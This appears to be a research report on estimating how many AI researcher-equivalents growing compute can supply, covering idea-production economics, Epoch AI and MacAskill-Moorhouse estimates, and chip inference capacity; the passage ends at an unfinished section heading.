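# Converting growth in computing power into growth in the number of effective AI researchers

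## Why research effort must keep growing, and what it means to count AI as researchers

Economists usually measure research effort by the number of full-time researchers in a field or country. That count leaves out artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which now write code, run experiments and prove theorems. How much of this work they do depends on how many computer chips are available to run them. Forecasters have therefore begun to convert computing power into an equivalent number of human researchers, to find out whether science can keep up its pace if the growth in effort comes from chips.

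Human research effort has had to grow to sustain economic growth because research productivity, the rate of progress per unit of effort, has fallen. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) models economic growth as research productivity multiplied by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. In the United States between 1930 and 2015, that number rose steeply while research productivity fell by about 5% a year. Two alternative wage series in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) give declines of 4.1% and 4.4% a year.

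Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's Law. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In drug research, the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell elevenfold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. One exception is cotton breeding, where research productivity rose on one of two measures.

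*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links patents to the records of all US private firms with employees. It also finds flat growth in sales per worker alongside a tripling of research spending, but disputes the explanation that ideas are getting harder to find. Patents per research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017, while the growth that remained after accounting for patents shrank, perhaps because firms now gain less from each other's ideas. This evidence is not conclusive, because patents capture only some ideas. If the paper is right, the 5% figure overstates how fast ideas are getting harder to find, and extra researchers alone might not restore growth.

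### How fast effort has to grow

Growth economists describe the problem with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start their survey of the returns to research from it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of knowledge or technology, $dA/dt$ is the speed at which it rises, $R$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant.

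The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) stands for duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them work toward the same result. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) stands for ideas getting harder to find. At $\beta = 0$, a fixed team raises $A$ by the same percentage every year. At $\beta = 1$, that percentage halves each time $A$ doubles.

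Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the proportional rate of progress, $g$:

$$g = \theta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

For $g$ to stay constant, the two changing factors on the right have to cancel. Since $A$ grows at rate $g$, the factor $A^{-\beta}$ shrinks at rate $\beta g$. The factor $R^{\lambda}$ grows at $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort, $g_R$. Setting the two equal gives the growth in effort that steady progress requires:

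$$g_R = \frac{\beta g}{\lambda}$$

Suppose research productivity falls by 5% a year. Progress is effort times productivity, so effort must rise by about 5% a year to keep progress at the same pace. At that rate, effort doubles every 14 years and grows roughly twelvefold in 50 years. The human research workforce grows more slowly. According to Bloom and colleagues, the number of researchers in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), China and Russia rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or about 3% a year.

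Research effort may have to grow a lot even when $\beta$ is small, if the technology improves quickly. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the appendix's estimates of $\beta$ are about 2.5 for the US economy and only 0.2 for Moore's Law. Effort in chip research thus grew about a fifth as fast as chip density, but density grew so quickly that this still meant 18 times as many researchers.

Growth rates alone can determine only the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, so they cannot separate duplication from difficulty. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, and it equals $g/g_R$ when progress is steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 1 for AI research, because the computing needed to create a model of a given ability has fallen to a third each year while staff and chips have each roughly tripled. *What if automating AI R&D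 triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields. If the ratio is between 1 and 1.9, research effort would have to multiply by between 1.8 and 3 every year for efficiency to keep tripling annually. AI companies have managed this by hiring and by buying chips, but hiring cannot continue at that rate for long.

### Chips, training, inference and tokens

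Most current AI systems of this kind are language models, which are programs with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters until it predicts text well, then usually train it further on tasks. Training a leading model takes hundreds of thousands of chips running continuously for several months, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

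Inference means using the finished model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and each token takes a certain amount of arithmetic. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop, writing tokens to plan, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. It may process millions of tokens in a day, most of which no human reads.

Compute means the computing power that AI uses. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Because chips differ in speed, researchers often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated computing power. For example, a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cover chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

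Compute has three uses in AI research, and confusing them makes the calculation wrong. Training compute creates a model. Inference compute runs the model, including any model that works as an automated researcher. Experimental compute tests ideas, for example by training a small model with a new method. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts only inference compute as a source of research labour, and warns that the resulting analysis cannot show whether a shortage of the other two would stop progress. The same limitation applies outside AI, where experiments may need a laboratory or a telescope.

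### From compute to researchers

The conversion itself is short:

$$N = \frac{K \times s \times w}{h}$$

$N$ is the number of researcher-equivalents. $K$ is the inference compute available in a day, $s$ is the share of it used for research, $w$ is the research work one unit of compute yields, and $h$ is the work one human researcher does in a day. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for inference, a tenth of them run research agents, and each of those chips does half a researcher's daily work. The company then has 500 researcher-equivalents.

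Since the terms multiply, their growth rates add:

$$g_N = g_K + g_s + g_w - g_h$$

The rates here are continuous, so they add, whereas yearly multiples such as "threefold" multiply. If human researchers work at a constant pace, $g_h$ is zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also hold the research share constant. They estimate that inference compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the work each unit yields grows tenfold, so AI research effort grows 25-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, uses lower figures for efficiency. It combines 2.5-fold growth in investment, about 1.5-fold in hardware and about threefold in the efficiency of running models, for a total of about 11-fold.

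Much of the gap comes from the efficiency term. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer their tenfold gain largely from falling prices per token. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, which also helps the stock of compute grow, so multiplying the efficiency gain by the growth in compute counts some of the same gain twice. Both calculations also hold model ability fixed. Better models may need far more compute for each task, as *From AGI to ASI* points out, and they may also do work that no number of weaker models could.

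Even 11-fold growth is far above the 5% a year that steady progress requires, but it applies only to AI research effort, while the 5% applies to all research effort, human and AI together. AI may start as a tiny part of that total. Suppose AI supplies 1% of a field's effort and grows tenfold a year while the number of humans stays the same. Total effort rises by 9% in the first year, from 100 to 109, and by 83% in the second, from 109 to 199. AI growth can therefore have little effect on the total for years and then quickly dominate it.

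That sum assumes that AI work adds to human work, which is wrong if some tasks can still be done only by humans. Cunningham and colleagues use a more cautious rule. They multiply the growth rate of each input (staff, experimental compute, inference compute) by its share of research spending, then add the results. If inference takes 5% of the budget, doubling inference compute raises total effort by only about 3.5%. The rule relies on companies dividing their budgets sensibly, and it works only for small changes, because the shares shift as AI improves.

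### Copies, hours and contributions

The same formula can return three quite different numbers, depending on what a forecaster puts into $w$ and $h$.

When both the supply of AI work and the amount a researcher needs are measured in tokens, $N$ is the number of copies running. A forecaster divides the tokens that the chips can produce in a day by the tokens that one researcher's day of work is assumed to need. Chan and colleagues estimate "at least millions" of top researchers for a single company this way, provided that models first reach expert level at today's running costs. Without that condition, the count includes agents that spend the whole day on a dead end.

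With human working time in both places, $N$ measures how many hours people would have needed to produce what the AI produced. This is closer to measuring research, but it overstates AI's contribution because people order more work when it becomes cheap, including tools and analyses that nobody would have paid a human to make. An AI that writes a thousand hours' worth of such code counts as replacing a thousand hours of human work, but it may have advanced the field very little.

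Research effort in the law of motion should be measured by its contribution to progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort this way, as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make an equivalent contribution. This is the right definition but also the hardest to measure. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, comes close to measuring it by scoring how efficiently a system uses compute in its research. When the testers gave the model Opus 5.0 a more elaborate procedure for thinking, at 53% higher total cost, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%. The 95% interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so the extra thinking may not have helped. A token count would have shown a clear increase in research labour whether it helped or not.

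Researchers' contributions also can't simply be added together. Tadepalli points out that in the standard equation, enough first-year computer-science students can always replace one outstanding AI researcher, and considers this implausible. The same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre model. Copies may also duplicate each other's work more than human colleagues do, since they have the same training and may have the same first idea. The historical value of $\lambda$ comes from data on human teams, and nobody has shown that it applies to AI copies.

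Each term therefore needs its own kind of evidence:

| Term | Evidence that bears on it | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute ($K$) | Chip sales, rated chip speeds, data-centre records | The split between training and inference is mostly guesswork |
| Research share ($s$) | Company disclosures, spending accounts, usage logs | Few companies publish them |
| Work per unit of compute ($w$) | Prices for a fixed level of ability, AI results on test tasks, trials in real research | Success on tests may not carry over to real projects |
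| Work of one researcher ($h$) | Human times on the same tasks | Researchers differ enormously in what they achieve |
| Duplication and difficulty ($\lambda$, $\beta$) | Long records of effort and progress in a field | Steady growth reveals only their ratio |

Of the terms in the formula, the research share has the least public data. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on inference. They do quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Over those six months, growth in the share could have outweighed everything else in the formula. Such growth cannot last long, because the share cannot exceed 100%. Once it reaches that limit, only more chips or more work per chip can add researchers.

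## Estimates that divide available compute by the compute one researcher needs

Most published counts leave out the research share, for lack of data. Forecasters take all the inference compute a company has and divide it by the amount that one person's work would need:

$$\text{workers} = \frac{\text{inference compute available per day}}{\text{inference compute for one person's day of work}}$$

Dividing available compute by the compute one researcher needs gives the number of AI researchers the chips could run if they did nothing else. Forecasters have done this division in tokens, in arithmetic operations and in hours of chip time. They know the available compute to within roughly a factor of ten. Their estimates differ mostly because they are much less certain how much compute it takes to do a day of human work.

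### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with its model GPT-5. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assigned 44% of them, about 480,000, to inference. It estimated that chips running a language model reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which left about $10^{25}$ FLOP a day.

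A model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter it uses. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters at a time, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, those messages come to 16 trillion tokens. Customers who connect their own software to the model might add a quarter, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

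Epoch AI estimated a human worker's output from the speed of thought, about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

To avoid that assumption, Epoch AI used software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and records how long skilled people take on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday of such tasks would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives an estimate of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

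Epoch AI kept both measures because the ratio of model tokens to human tokens for the same work depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thought. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI stresses that the count covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do. The world has roughly ten million researchers, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If OpenAI's chips had supplied 7 million more, the research workforce would have grown by 70% in 2025. Nothing like that happened, because ChatGPT's users were asking for things other than research and GPT-5 could not do much of what researchers do.

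These levels are out of date, and scaling them from one company to the world is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would put the world total at 47 to 70 million workers if everyone used chips as OpenAI did. Epoch AI's newer *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates world capacity directly, putting the output of Nvidia's latest chips at 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each request contains.

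### Tokens, chip-hours and copies

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used the token method, dividing $10^{13}$ tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day to get 20 million researchers. Allowing the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, they gave a range of 2 to 200 million.

The 500,000 comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents ran for up to eight hours. It is the average amount of text an agent wrote in a run, regardless of what the run achieved. The 20 million are therefore agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time by one agent.

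The figure also leaves out the tokens the agents read. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed points out that the average run read about 29 million. Reading a token usually takes less compute than writing one, especially when the system can reuse text it has already processed. If reading took just as much, the 20 million would shrink about sixtyfold, to about 340,000. The right correction is probably much smaller, but it could easily matter more than the difference between two forecasters' estimates of OpenAI's chips.

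Compute needs can also be estimated from prices instead of token counts. According to caseymilkweed, about $80 of model use in METR's study did the work of 13 human hours, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. Amazon's cloud service charged about twice that for an hour on an H100, so about half an H100-hour replaced an hour of expert labour. Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 4 million H100s, enough to do about 8 million hours of human work every hour.

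caseymilkweed compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that the chips could replace about 1% of them. But chips run all day and people work about eight hours, so the chips could match 24 million full-time workers, or 2.4%. That is six workers per H100-equivalent, against about 15 in Epoch AI's median. The two are close partly because both rely on METR's tasks. The price of chip time matters too: at $3 an hour, $6 would buy two H100-hours, and each chip would match only 1.5 workers.

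Some forecasters separate the number of copies from their speed. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected a leading company to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. Multiplying the two figures gives 50 million workers, but speed and number are not interchangeable in research. One copy at that speed can finish a month of reasoning in about 14 hours, while 50 copies at human speed can do so only if the reasoning divides into 50 parts that can be done at the same time. The fast copy still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

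When forecasters don't know a company's inference compute, they can estimate it from a training run, since the chips that trained a model can also run it. Suppose training took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP over 100 days. The chips then delivered about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second. If each token takes $10^{12}$ FLOP, the chips could generate 2.3 million tokens a second, enough for 230,000 AI workers at ten tokens a second each. This is a minimum, because the company may own other chips.

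### Counting brains

An older approach compares computers with the human brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates of the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough to match those abilities, given the right software.

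Epoch AI applied that figure to OpenAI's chips. A brain running all day at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second would need $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Dividing $10^{25}$ by this gives 116,000, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger.

The brain-based count differs most from the estimate of 80 million workers based on thinking speed, which is about 700 times larger. The brain-based count assumes each worker uses compute 24 hours a day instead of eight, which accounts for a factor of three. The rest comes from the compute used per token. A person thinks about 8.4 tokens a second, so a brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second would use about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per token. GPT-5 used about $5 \times 10^{11}$, by Epoch AI's figures, which is more than 200 times less.

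Some of the brain's extra arithmetic goes into seeing, moving and other work that a language model does not do. Some of it may make a human thought more valuable than a token from GPT-5. Estimates based on thinking speed assume that none of this extra arithmetic matters, while estimates based on the brain's total computation assume that all of it does. METR's tasks offer a partial test because both people and models completed them. GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same time, which suggests that, at least in software, each of its tokens accomplished less than a human one, but not hundreds of times less.

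| Basis for a day of human work | FLOP per worker per day | Workers from OpenAI's 2025 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on METR's tasks | $4 \times 10^{17}$ to $4 \times 10^{18}$ | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second | $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ | About 100,000 |
| Brain at $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second | $8.6 \times 10^{17}$ to $8.6 \times 10^{21}$ | About 1,200 to 12 million |

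The last row uses the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, and the result is wide enough to include Epoch AI's 7 million. Carlsmith also warns that $10^{15}$ is an amount that would probably be enough, not an estimate of the minimum or of the brain's equivalent. A more efficient program might need much less. Memory could also limit a computer that can do enough arithmetic.

The counts vary so widely that they support only rough conclusions about levels. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI companies together employ on the order of 10,000 people, and nearly all the counts for OpenAI alone are well above that. So once models can do an AI researcher's whole job at 2025 running costs, a company could probably run far more of them than it employs people. The division cannot show whether models can do that job, or whether their research would be worth as much as a person's. METR's tasks come closest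 to measuring value because they require a working result, but that result is a finished piece of software rather than a discovery.

### How MacAskill and Moorhouse get 25-fold growth

The method is more useful for estimating growth rates than for estimating the number of researchers. If a day of human work takes 8 million tokens and a forecaster assumes 240,000, every year's count is about 33 times too high, but the growth rate is unaffected as long as the number of tokens per day of work stays constant. The growth rate also depends on the unit, because a token-based count rises when models need less compute per token, whereas a brain-based count grows only as fast as available compute.

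In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year after reaching parity with human effort, if current trends continued to that point. They define parity as the point at which AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

Their efficiency term comes mainly from prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022. By early 2025, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04 per million tokens. They convert this 500-fold fall into a tenfold efficiency gain a year, but the two prices are about 2.3 years apart, which implies a gain closer to 15-fold a year.

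The hardware term starts from Nvidia's installed chips, whose total computing power had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that inference keeps a steady share of the total. As a check, they note that the revenue of major AI companies was growing two- to threefold a year while new chips delivered 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Twofold revenue growth would then mean 2.7-fold growth in inference. They settle on 2.5:

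$$10 \times 2.5 = 25$$

At that rate, AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months. The hardware figure has held up well. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute grew 2.6-fold over a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold.

The tenfold efficiency gain is less well supported, even apart from the double-counting of cheaper hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. Effective training compute was growing more than tenfold a year, so by this rule running costs should fall about tenfold a year.

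In one of their notes, they derive a less favourable rule for language models. Halving a model's size halves the compute needed to run it. But developers scale training text with model size, so halving the size cuts training compute to a quarter. Halving the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability therefore takes a fourfold gain in effective training compute. By this rule, a tenfold gain in effective training compute reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and the total comes to 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, more than estimates of any other input to that model of AI research.

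### Whether the growth figure is too low or too high

Three assumptions connect growth in computing to growth in research effort: research keeps a constant share of inference compute, all the gains go to running more copies and none to smarter models or longer thinking, and research effort rises in proportion to the number of copies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the result is too low because developers could also train smarter models or let each model think for longer. They expect smarter models to achieve more than a larger number of models of the same ability. As evidence that quality can beat numbers, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player, beat a "world" team. Four world-class players suggested the team's moves, and tens of thousands of people voted on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that improvements after a model's main training might contribute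 another threefold a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

That last step probably counts some gains twice. The fall in price at a fixed test score already includes anything later training contributed to the cheaper model. Many of these improvements also work by having the model write more tokens before it answers, so they use some of the compute the calculation assigns to extra copies.

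The assumption of a constant research share describes AI companies poorly. Dean expected the leading company to shift compute from serving customers to automated research, and OpenAI's reported 100-fold rise in internal coding use also suggests this shift. While the share is rising, AI research effort grows faster than the calculation implies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the assumption about copies is also unrealistic, since most users choose models close to the best available. Whether this makes 25 too low depends on how much research a smarter or more thoughtful model adds, which nobody has measured well. Across four settings in *TasteVal*, Opus 5.0 used experiments more efficiently as it spent more tokens thinking, although the gain at the top setting was uncertain. Chan and colleagues assume that gains in ability raise the effective number of researchers in direct proportion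 to gains in training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". The chess game offers some evidence, but chess rewards the single best move, while much research can be divided among many people.

Treating effort as proportional to the number of copies is more likely to make 25 too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for duplicated work when they convert effort into progress, by setting $\lambda$ at 0.75, so that doubling research effort makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their projections assume that this ratio holds however large the effort becomes.

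In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the tools for dividing and combining work limit how much effort a field can use at any moment. For example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. AI copies have an advantage in working together, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. But they also have similar biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

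A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits the point to Trammell, shows how much depends on the way the pace of progress scales with research effort. Suppose effort grows ten-million-fold and ideas get no harder to find. If every doubling of effort makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the pace rises about 180,000-fold. If the pace instead follows the logarithm of effort, it rises only 13-fold. Both curves give the same response to a small increase in effort today, so small changes in the size of research teams cannot show which is right.

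Trammell proposes an experiment to find how many AI agents can work on a problem before additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They could also test whether better coordination tools raise the limit on useful group size.

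## Hardware records: how fast the capacity to run AI is growing

Chip sales are the best-recorded part of the calculation, because most large chip makers publish their revenue every quarter. Their accounts suggest that the world's AI compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year, the same figure MacAskill and Moorhouse used. The capacity to run AI agents has recently grown faster than this, because newer chips can serve more agents at the same rated speed.

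### Chips sold and chips in use

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. The signs may reflect a lull between product generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its next chips, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

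Growth in a single quarter can differ greatly from the trend. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third fiscal quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. The combined computing power of the chips shipped grew even faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful.

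AI researchers can run on any working chip, so their number depends on the total stock of chips rather than the latest quarter's sales. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. Chips sold in the past year then make up 60% of the stock, and chips sold in the past two years make up 84%. If sales then levelled off, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second. A slowdown in sales therefore takes a year or more to show fully in the number of AI researchers that the stock can run.

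The delay helps explain why an earlier Epoch AI estimate put the total's growth at 3.3-fold a year. That estimate covered the period since 2022, so it included the surge of 2023. The total passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Broadcom's shipments in one quarter later that year equaled about 13% of that January total.

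### Why chips have no fixed output of tokens

A chip's rated speed measures how much arithmetic it can do. To estimate how many tokens it can handle, forecasters also need to know how fast it can move data, because a language model processes input and generates output in different ways.

The model first processes all of a request's text at once and stores the results in memory, in the KV cache. This stage, called prefill, needs a lot of arithmetic but moves little data. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the request's KV cache from memory again. Each token needs little arithmetic, so the chips spend most of decode waiting for data.

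In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI calculated both stages for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It assumed the model runs on Nvidia's GB200 system, a rack of 72 connected chips. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes.

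A rack can share each pass among many requests. Suppose it handles $B$ requests together, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. Servers can overlap the two stages, using the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle to start reading the next requests. The time to finish the batch is then whichever is longer, the arithmetic or the data movement:

$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B) \text{ milliseconds}$$

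The 869 is the time spent fetching parameters, which is the same however many requests share the rack. The $0.5B$ is the time spent fetching all the requests' stored results. With 100 requests, the rack takes 919 milliseconds and generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 870 requests, it takes 1.3 seconds and generates about 667,000 tokens a second, six times as many. Beyond 870 requests, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding more only makes each user wait longer.

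The rack reaches its arithmetic limit with fewer requests when the texts are longer, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and this part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. When each request has 25,000 tokens to read, the rack reaches the limit at about 130 requests instead of 870.

Software also changes the result. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a given batch size but raises total output only 1.6- to 2-fold, because it does not speed up prefill.

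### What the world's newest chips could produce

Epoch AI then applied the model to all of the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and made up about 40% of the world's AI compute.

Real systems fall short of their ratings, so Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. The runs came from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with an added delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This adjustment cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Most of the test systems were much smaller than a full rack, so the rack estimate is an extrapolation.

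| Tokens read and written per request | Tokens written per second | Tokens read and written per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The last column follows from the other two. From the shortest requests to the longest, the number of tokens written falls 40-fold, but the total number of tokens processed falls less than threefold. Most of the drop in tokens written comes from the extra input processed per token of output.

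The RE-Bench agents used for Chan and colleagues' count read about 58 tokens for each one they wrote, a ratio between those of Epoch AI's medium and long requests. At 500,000 written tokens per agent-workday, the Blackwell chips could have supplied between about 90 million and 1 billion agent-workdays every day if they had done nothing else. This twelvefold range comes entirely from differences in how much the agents read.

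The lower figure is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treated each request as new text, but a coding agent sends nearly the same text at every step, with a little added at the end. A server that has stored its results for the earlier text needs to process only the addition. SemiAnalysis describes this reuse as extremely high in agent work. Long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, however, so operators have to move some of the stored results to slower memory or disks.

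Epoch AI expects the output of a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. It found total arithmetic speed growing at that rate and total memory speed growing 4.1-fold, and the slower of the two eventually sets the limit. (Its rough measures of the demand for tokens were growing about tenfold.)

### Measuring the capacity to run agents

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the total agent capacity of all chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with a new measure of how well each chip runs agents. Rated compute, counted in 8-bit operations as is usual, grew 2.6-fold over the same year, so each unit of it could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

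The new measure is the Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Memory matters because decode depends on it and long conversations fill it. Communication matters because large models do not fit on one chip. Kimi K2.6, for example, needs 500 gigabytes of memory and a GB200 chip has about 186, so several chips must exchange results for every token.

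A chip's rated speed can be a very poor guide to how much real agent work it can do. The testing company Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system to measure how many agents it can serve at once without becoming too slow. Nvidia reports that on this test a GB300 system served 57.5 agents per chip, against 1.4 for the older H200, a 41-fold gain from a chip with only about twice as much memory. Per megawatt, the gain was about 24-fold.

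Nvidia, which sells the newer system, published the comparison, and it covers only one model. If that model took up most of the older system's memory, little would have been left for the agents' stored text, and a smaller model might have shown a much smaller gain. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) also points out that the balance of arithmetic, memory speed and memory size a system needs varies widely with the model and the task. No single index can therefore give the right growth rate for every kind of research agent.

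Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow. Much of the gain came from newer chips making up a larger share of total compute, which can happen only once per generation. Suppose a unit of compute on a new chip serves twice as many agents as a unit on an old one. Raising the new chips' share of compute from 20% to 70% increases the average number of agents per unit by 42%, but going from 70% to 100% adds only another 18%. Rubin chips could produce a similar gain if they improve on Blackwell by as much as Blackwell improved on its predecessor.

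| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Compute of all chips sold to date, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
| Tokens from a model of fixed size, Epoch AI's projection | 3.4-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5 months |

The projected 3.4-fold growth now looks somewhat high for work limited by arithmetic speed, since rated compute grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year. But rated compute counts 8-bit operations, and Kimi K2.6 does much of its arithmetic in 4-bit numbers. A GB300 rack can do 50% more 4-bit operations per second than a GB200 rack, a gain that rated compute does not include.

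Forecasters counting AI researchers could use the 4.6-fold figure instead of MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2.5. But the pair's efficiency term is based on prices, which already reflect hardware improvements, so the larger figure would worsen the double-counting unless forecasters removed hardware from that term.

### How Epoch AI counts chips, and how wrong the counts can be

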